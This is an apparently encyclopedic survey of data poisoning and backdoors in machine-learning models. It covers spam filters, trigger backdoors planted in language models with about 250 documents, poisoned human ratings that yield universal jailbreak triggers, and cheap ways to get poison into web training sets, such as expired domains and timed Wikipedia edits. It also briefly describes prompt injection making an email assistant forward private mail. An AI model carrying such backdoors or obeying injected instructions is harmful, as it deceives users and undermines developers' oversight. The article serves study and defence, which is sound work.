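# Data poisoning and data corruption in AI systems trained on human-generated content

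## How training data can be corrupted, and what the corruption can do

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It is one kind of data corruption, which is any damage to training data, deliberate or accidental, that makes a model worse or different. Machine learning systems are vulnerable to corruption because they learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model. Strangers made most of these examples by writing web pages, labelling photographs, composing sample answers and rating the answers of earlier models. Researchers began publishing on the problem in the early 2000s, when the systems at risk were spam filters and detectors of computer worms. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

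### How one example moves a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and training is the search for good values. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's output lies from the answer attached to that example. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal for an image classifier as choosing the parameters Θ that minimise

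Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i),

where x_i is a picture, z_i is its correct label, and F_Θ(x_i) is the model's output for that picture. Minimising this sum is the same as minimising the average loss. A language model in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, needs no separate labels. It has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected mostly from the web, so the text supplies its own answers.

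Training proceeds in small steps. Each step calculates, for every example in a batch, which direction to move the parameters to lower the loss on that example, then moves them in the average of those directions. Each example therefore influences the parameters, and training settles near the point where these directions average to zero. The calculation does not depend on who wrote an example or whether it is true.

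If a share ε of the data is poisoned (the poison rate), the training loss becomes a weighted mix:

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ).

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the effect of poisoning when the clean and poison losses are both smooth and the clean data have a well-defined best solution. At a small poison rate ε, the parameters shift by about −ε H⁻¹ g, where g is the gradient of the poison loss minus the gradient of the clean loss, and H is the curvature of the clean loss, both measured at the clean solution. The shift is proportional to ε, and a gradient difference of a given size moves the parameters furthest in the directions where the clean loss curves least. Performance on clean data suffers much less, in proportion to ε², because the clean loss is nearly flat close to its minimum. Halving a small poison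 rate would therefore reduce this loss of performance to about a quarter.

In their own pretraining runs, however, Halder and colleagues found that the damage scaled as a power of ε whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

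### Where human-made material gets in

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the usual stages of training a language model in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The developer first pretrains the model on web text, then post-trains it to act as an assistant. In post-training, people write good responses to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards answers that this second model scores highly.

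Researchers have attacked all of these stages in experiments, but some stages require much more access than others. Anyone can put a page on the web, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on later stages assume someone who can modify a part of the pipeline that ordinary web users cannot reach. Organisations often lower that barrier by collecting example answers through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of vetting such contributions as an opportunity for attackers.

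Poisoning the ratings used to train a model can give an attacker only limited control over what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were trained on human preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. Such attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The rate was 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen, even though both models had learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs. One possible reason is that this kind of training teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which is not quite the same as teaching it to write that answer. The attack also required poisoning 10% of all ratings, which is a large share for an outsider to control.

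People don't check all the training data by hand, mainly because there is too much of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. At 250 words a minute, and counting four tokens as three words, one person would need about 275,000 working years to read that once. Many datasets are also lists of links to other people's servers, so the content can change after somebody has approved the list. An attacker may be able to buy a lapsed web domain and replace its content. Developers filter web text automatically, but corruption discovered late is expensive to fix. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that repair may mean retraining a model from scratch.

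Sets of example answers and ratings are far smaller, so people can read a good part of them. But they depend on judgement, and when a rater prefers the worse of two answers, a reader can't tell from the rating alone whether the rater was careless, eccentric or hostile.

### Accidents and attacks

Most corruption is accidental. Labellers misread pictures, web pages contain mistakes, and extraction software garbles text. Duplicates also do damage, because a page that appears a hundred times in a training set is weighted a hundred times as heavily as a page that appears once. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list noisy and biased data among the causes of hallucination, the confident production of false statements, and for that reason treat hallucination mainly as a reliability problem. Text written by earlier models is a newer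 source of accidental corruption, and training on it can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

A wrong label has the same effect on training whether it came from a tired worker or a saboteur. But honest mistakes tend to scatter, so their effects partly cancel unless everyone makes the same mistake. An attacker can choose the most harmful examples and make them all push the model in the same direction.

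Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, measured how much more damage a deliberately altered training image can do than a simple labelling mistake. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin it can find, so the position of the boundary depends mostly on the examples nearest to it. The researchers trained such machines on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell one digit from another, such as 7 from 1. They then added a single image with the wrong label, as a careless labeller might, and the error rate was 2–5%. Next they altered that image in small steps, each time computing which change to its pixels would raise the error most and then retraining. The error rate rose to 15–20%, and the altered image ended up looking like a blurred mix of the two digits.

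### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. A competitor might want that, or someone protesting against the collection of their work. Such an attack is also the easiest to detect because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, a large fall in accuracy shows up in the figures developers already monitor. For a language model, the corresponding sign is a rise in perplexity on clean text.

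A subtler attacker leaves a model's general ability intact and changes a particular belief or preference, so that the model, for example, gives a false account of an event or favours one company's products. The closest category in the security literature is targeted poisoning, which alters a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Everyone who asks about the chosen subject gets the altered answer. A tester can find the change by asking the right question, but an assistant can face an unlimited number of questions, and the change will barely affect an average score over thousands of other questions. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

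A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present in its input. Gu and colleagues built one into a classifier of American traffic signs by adding images of stop signs with a small sticker to the training set and labelling them as speed limits. The model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

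Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because developers test a model on examples held back from training, or on new ones of the same kind, and none of them contains the trigger. Suppose a buyer tries 10,000 photographs of signs without stickers. Even if the model gets them all right, it could still do anything when a sign has a sticker. To find the fault by testing, the buyer would have to guess the trigger, and the attacker was free to choose something nobody would guess. Clean training examples almost never contain the trigger either, so they do little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Because accuracy on clean examples doesn't reveal a backdoor, papers on backdoors report both the attack success rate with the trigger present and the accuracy without it.

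### Attacks that leave the model unchanged

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with poisoning, but it places instructions in material that a model reads while it is working, not in its training data. For example, an assistant that handles email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward private correspondence, and follow them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many such weaknesses arise because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them.

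Someone can corrupt a chatbot's answers by planting false pages, even if the pages contain no instructions. Many chatbots search the web or a document store before they answer, then write their reply from what they find, so a false page in the search results can lead to a false answer. Researchers sometimes call this "knowledge base poisoning", an unfortunate name because the model's parameters don't change.

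If a model behaves badly because of a page or email it reads while in use, the operator can stop the behaviour by removing that text. A poisoned model continues to behave badly even after every poisoned page is gone from the web, because the effect is stored in its parameters. The same page can cause both problems, since a chatbot may look it up and a crawler may collect it for the next training run.

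### A worked example: the spam filter

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Take a filter that has learned from 1,000 good messages and 1,000 spam messages. The word "meeting" appears in 100 of the good ones and 5 of the spam, or 10% against 0.5%. If spam and good mail are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a message containing "meeting" is spam is

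0.005 / (0.005 + 0.100) = 4.8%.

Now a spammer sends 200 more messages that all contain the word, and the user, quite correctly, marks them as spam. The filter has then seen 1,200 spam messages, 205 of them with "meeting", which is 17.1%. The good mail has not changed. The new figure is

0.171 / (0.171 + 0.100) = 63%.

A word that counted heavily in a message's favour now counts slightly against it. The spammer has changed only how often a harmless word appears in spam. Every label in the training set is right, so checking the labels would reveal nothing to correct.

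Filters combine the scores of many words, so one word will not usually decide a message's fate, but an attacker can put many words in one message. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to SpamBayes, a free filter that scores words by the same formula and then adjusts the scores of rarely seen ones. They filled each attack message with an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misjudged so much good mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it, and spammers benefit when users switch the filter off.

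The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary attack contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. The poison rate can therefore differ greatly depending on whether a study counts documents or words.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the bid's words correctly, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages.

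### Before language models

Spam filters were the first target, although much of the early work concerned evasion, in which the spammer disguises a message without affecting the filter's training. At a conference at MIT in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented attacks that added innocent words to a spam message to get it past a filter. Two years later, he reviewed the field in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) and found only a few attempts to corrupt what a filter had learned. He added one of his own, which needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

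One of the attempts he reviewed was training-time poisoning. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added about 100 common English words to each spam message in a public test collection. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for a simple filter, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for a better one. Both filters still caught all the spam, but they marked more legitimate mail as spam. Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, because established filters had already learned from plenty of clean mail. The big spammers would also all have had to cooperate, when any one of them could do better by defecting. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, but the paper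 by Stern and colleagues is two years older.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues turned making poisoned data into an optimisation problem that an attacker could solve with a computer. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data. They acknowledged that this was generally unrealistic and intended it as a worst case.

Attacks on deployed systems were rarer, and Vassilev and colleagues list three. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, after users had spent less than 24 hours poisoning it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In an undated case, people submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, to make the service misclassify that family of programs. All three systems kept learning from new material after release,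 so attackers could poison them and quickly see whether it had worked.

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors to image classifiers in 2017 and showed that a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. When they retrained a classifier of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, the new model still lost about 25% of its accuracy, on average, when the trigger was in the picture. They assumed the attacker was a company hired to train the model, with control of the whole training procedure as well as the data. Someone who posts text on the web controls only a tiny fraction of the training data, but Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

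## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a language model at every size they tried. They held the number of poisoned documents constant as the amount of clean text grew. Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models should be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

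### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

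Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained, whereas many other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

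To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Text was visibly broken when the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while the output without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

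The result varied more across model sizes with 250 documents than with 500. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly from 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, all four sizes learned it at about the same stage of training and to a similar degree. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have had only slightly too few.

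The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model the poison rate was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

For the smallest it was 0.0035%. The rate differed by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked in both cases.

### Why the count could matter more than the rate

In the main comparison, bigger models were also trained on more clean data. The extra text could have diluted the poison while the bigger models learned more from each poisoned document, with the two effects cancelling out. The runs on half and twice the usual text help to separate these effects because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. Across that fourfold range, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution seems to have been weak.

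A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose training uses a learning rate η (the size of each step) and batches of B examples, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss on the i-th poisoned example. Over the whole of training, N poisoned examples contribute a total movement of

−(η/B) Σ g_i, summed from i = 1 to N.

The size of the training set does not appear in this sum. It would matter if clean examples counteracted the poisoned ones, but almost none of them contain the trigger. The calculation is only a rough guide, since real training methods rescale their steps and the gradients change as the model learns.

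General damage to a model is different, because the poisoned and clean text then have opposing effects on the same predictions. Halder and colleagues found that this damage follows the poison rate, so the 250-document figure can't be used to estimate how much poison would make a model worse at everything.

Earlier work had suggested that larger models learn more from the same poisoned data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. The harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, politically slanted answers, or code that became insecure when a trigger was present. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. For the insecure code, though, the trend after five passes through the data was too weak to rule out chance,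 and in Google's Gemma-2 series the larger models appeared to learn less.

Bowen and colleagues suggested that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or that safety training may be easier to remove from them. Their experiment couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training set, because every training set was the same size, so 0.5% always meant 25 poisoned examples and 2% always meant 100. The lowest rate they tried, 0.5%, was thousands of times higher than the rate at which Souly and colleagues later poisoned their largest model.

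### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Gibberish is easy to teach because any sufficiently disordered output will do. Souly and colleagues therefore also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, which requires fluent text of a particular kind. To save computing time, they started from a half-trained version of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found similar attack success rates among models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

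They then trained versions of Pythia from three points in its original training run on fully poisoned batches, at the same learning rate. The earliest version had seen 35,000 of the run's 143,000 batches of clean text, and the latest had seen 142,000. About four poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor in all three, so more clean training beforehand gave no visible protection.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of each poisoned batch, which the simple sum above would not predict. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison before it learns the behaviour. Four wholly poisoned batches held about 4,100 examples but produced only four updates. An outsider's poisoned pages would be scattered through the training data anyway.

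The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. They paired each poisoned example with one in which the assistant refused a harmful request that had no trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, but the attack required more poisoned examples.

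For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted the results with the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the training set and β is the poison count. Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count needed for any given success rate by only about five. The researchers caution that small changes to the data or the search method could have produced a different equation, so it is safer to trust the trend than the exact form.

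The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given attack and training method. In sets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed to poison GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small, constant number also sufficed against a safety classifier, a model that screens requests for harmful content. Some attacks don't follow this pattern, including one in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* whose success depended on the proportion of training examples that were poisoned.

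### What later training does to the backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors' attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models that had all started near 100%. The clean training also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Poison that came early in training would therefore leave a weaker backdoor, but one that people were less likely to set off by accident.

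Clean fine-tuning reduced the attack's success more. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but it was much less effective when the learning rate shrank towards zero. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an attacker can't count on either position.

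The researchers also tried a stand-in for safety training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the poison had taught. Ordinary safety training may similarly weaken a backdoor that releases harmful answers, but a developer has no reason to train against an odd behaviour that nobody suspects.

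None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training, so the study does not show that a finished assistant would keep a backdoor from 250 documents. Souly and colleagues describe earlier evidence on this question as inconclusive. In 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that made a model output gibberish survived post-training, but those that bypassed safety training mostly did not.

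### How far the result reaches

Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards. A model with 520 billion parameters would be trained on an estimated 11 trillion tokens, 42 times as many as the largest training set in the study, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of that data. The number of documents required barely changed over a 20-fold range in model size, which is a reason to expect it to hold somewhat beyond that range. But this is an extrapolation, and Anthropic said it was unclear how far the trend would continue.

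The pretraining experiments also used behaviours that do little harm, such as producing gibberish or switching to German on command. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules. The Llama experiments did make a model drop its safety rules, but through fine-tuning data, which is harder for outsiders to reach.

The study's most important assumption for real attacks is that the poisoned documents are already in the training set. Souly and colleagues put them there themselves. An outsider has to get text into a crawl and past data curation, and may have to publish many more than 250 pages for 250 to survive. Anthropic argued that this access, rather than the exact number of documents, was already the attacker's main limit, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. That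 seems right, and the study lowered the estimate of how many documents an attacker needs without measuring how hard it is to get them into the training set.

### Poisoned human ratings

Studies of attacks on human ratings have a longer record of reporting results as percentages. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack by one of the people who compare a model's answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to them and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to any request to bypass the model's safety training.

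The attack easily corrupted the reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered its accuracy at preferring the harmless answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on clean comparisons stayed about the same even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

For models of up to 13 billion parameters, an attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, to transfer the backdoor to the assistant. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can choose some of the requests but cannot write the answers or score them directly, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr needed less poisoned data when they trained for longer or confined the attack to one topic, such as murder.

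Later results are mixed. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to plant a harmful backdoor. But the weak results in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* came from the same method at a poison rate of 10%. In that attack, the trigger was the subject of AI, and the aim was to make the model speak ill of AI unprompted. How easy the attack is therefore depends on more than the training method.

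*PoisonBench* (2024) is a benchmark for attacks of this kind. It poisons only the preference data and leaves the earlier fine-tuning stage clean. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect, so a small increase in the share can change the outputs disproportionately. Models also reacted to trigger variations that were absent from their training data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on post-training attacks, including attacks on ratings, did not test how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. That work therefore does not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples was decisive.

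Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone without being hired as a rater, but only if the developer trains the model on users' votes. The user writes a prompt that makes the model sometimes produce the desired falsehood at random, then votes for the answers that contain it. In experiments, this planted invented facts and false financial news in the model and made it more likely to write insecure code.

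### Does clean data dilute the poison?

If the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor forms, adding clean data is a poor defence and may even help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to teach it a hidden malicious action. The model never acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

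The backdoor was more likely to stay hidden when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In those runs, 31 of 36 backdoored models performed the malicious action on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did, and the others would have been easier to catch. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so their runs test whether clean data dilutes the poison less thoroughly than those of Souly and colleagues.

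Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where poisoned data had almost no effect until they added clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name, which served as the trigger. They kept only properly formatted lists, so the examples contained no German. Such lists can still pass a habit from one copy of a model to another, an effect called subliminal learning.

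They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the unaltered model had written for users with other names or no name. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user gave the trigger name, and never when the user gave another name. For the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, adding the extra lists raised the rate of German answers to the trigger name from 0% to 98.7%.

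Longer training alone did not produce the German answers. Qwen3-8B gave none after training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with only poison. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% poison was 36.7% and the peak came at 35% poison, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact numbers.

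Clarke and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The number task and the trigger name always occur together, so the model can connect its German habit with either. The task is more prominent, and tying the habit to it takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the habit doesn't appear in the answers. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the trigger name as the best explanation for it.

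They put this into a small regression model. The share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L would be only 6%.

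The formula fits several of the results. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions, which makes q close to 0, reduced German answers to 0%. The attack also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers 18.0% of the time. But when the clean examples match perfectly, the formula predicts a peak near an even split of clean and poisoned data, not at 30–35% poison. It also doesn't account for Gemma learning the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

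Dilution did eventually weaken the smallest dose of poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished as the clean lists rose from 25,000 to 200,000 and the average batch held less than one poisoned example, but with 1,500 it survived even 400,000 clean lists. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo did not need an average of one poisoned example per batch, since they trained on one example at a time and fewer than one in a thousand was poisoned. However, their examples showed the German openly, which probably made them much easier to learn from.

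The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned models to name birds, giving the trigger user obsolete names from a nineteenth-century book. With 600 such examples, at most 10.0% of answers to general questions sounded as if they came from that century. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the figure to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, although the model that judged the answers was lenient.

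In a test closer to safety work, the poisoned examples were answers that cheated on a grading test, each paired with an instruction to pass the test above all else. Developers use such instructions hoping that a model will behave badly only when asked to. Trained only on these examples, Qwen gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

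An image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it mistook 60.5%. The patch had worked on the digits 0 to 4 all along, so here the clean data extended an existing backdoor to new digits.

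These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose training data already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues always included vast amounts of clean text, and their Llama runs paired each poisoned request with a clean one. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and only with fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether clean data can strengthen poison in the same way during pretraining.

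Developers can miss a backdoor if they test a batch of data on its own. A model fine-tuned only on the suspect examples may behave normally, while a model trained on those examples together with the rest of the training set may have the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark where examples came from, such as distinctive templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

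## How poisoned web comments reach a training set

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training data, and most earlier research had also assumed that an attacker could get poison into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and found two cheap ways to get poison in.

### Buying expired domains

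Many large image datasets are only lists of links with captions, because storing and copying the pictures would be expensive and might breach copyright or privacy. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the images from their original sites, sometimes years later. By then someone else may have bought an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

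In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets had the highest shares. Not every expired domain was for sale, but at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the largest dataset and at least 0.61% of one of the smallest. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of its domains had already expired.

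This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out how many people still downloaded from them. They logged the requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures to text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second test, it made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

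They found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. In the one dataset for which they still had the original images, a single domain had changed hands and begun serving different pictures, which were advertisements from its new owner, a domain speculator.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies, or snapshots, which developers use for training. Volunteers revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but a snapshot that copies an article before the revert keeps the vandalised text permanently. The English edition makes two snapshots a month and works through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually use the public record of past edits to estimate, to within about half an hour, when a snapshot would reach a given article.

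An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but late enough that a volunteer is unlikely to undo the change first. The researchers estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. In 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The smaller editions finish their snapshots faster and change less from one snapshot to the next, which makes the timing easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

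### Checksums and unpredictable snapshots

The remedy for expired domains is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code. The publisher lists a checksum for each image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, they added checksums to six of the ten datasets. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the warning became public, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still lacked checksums.

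One reason may be that requiring an exact match would discard many images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, often because a website had resized or recompressed them. Looser checksums tolerate small changes, but an attacker can alter a picture so that it still passes.

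For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would usually remove an edit made at a random moment before the article was copied, and about 89.5% of articles would be safe. Wikipedia could also wait a day before releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. That would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

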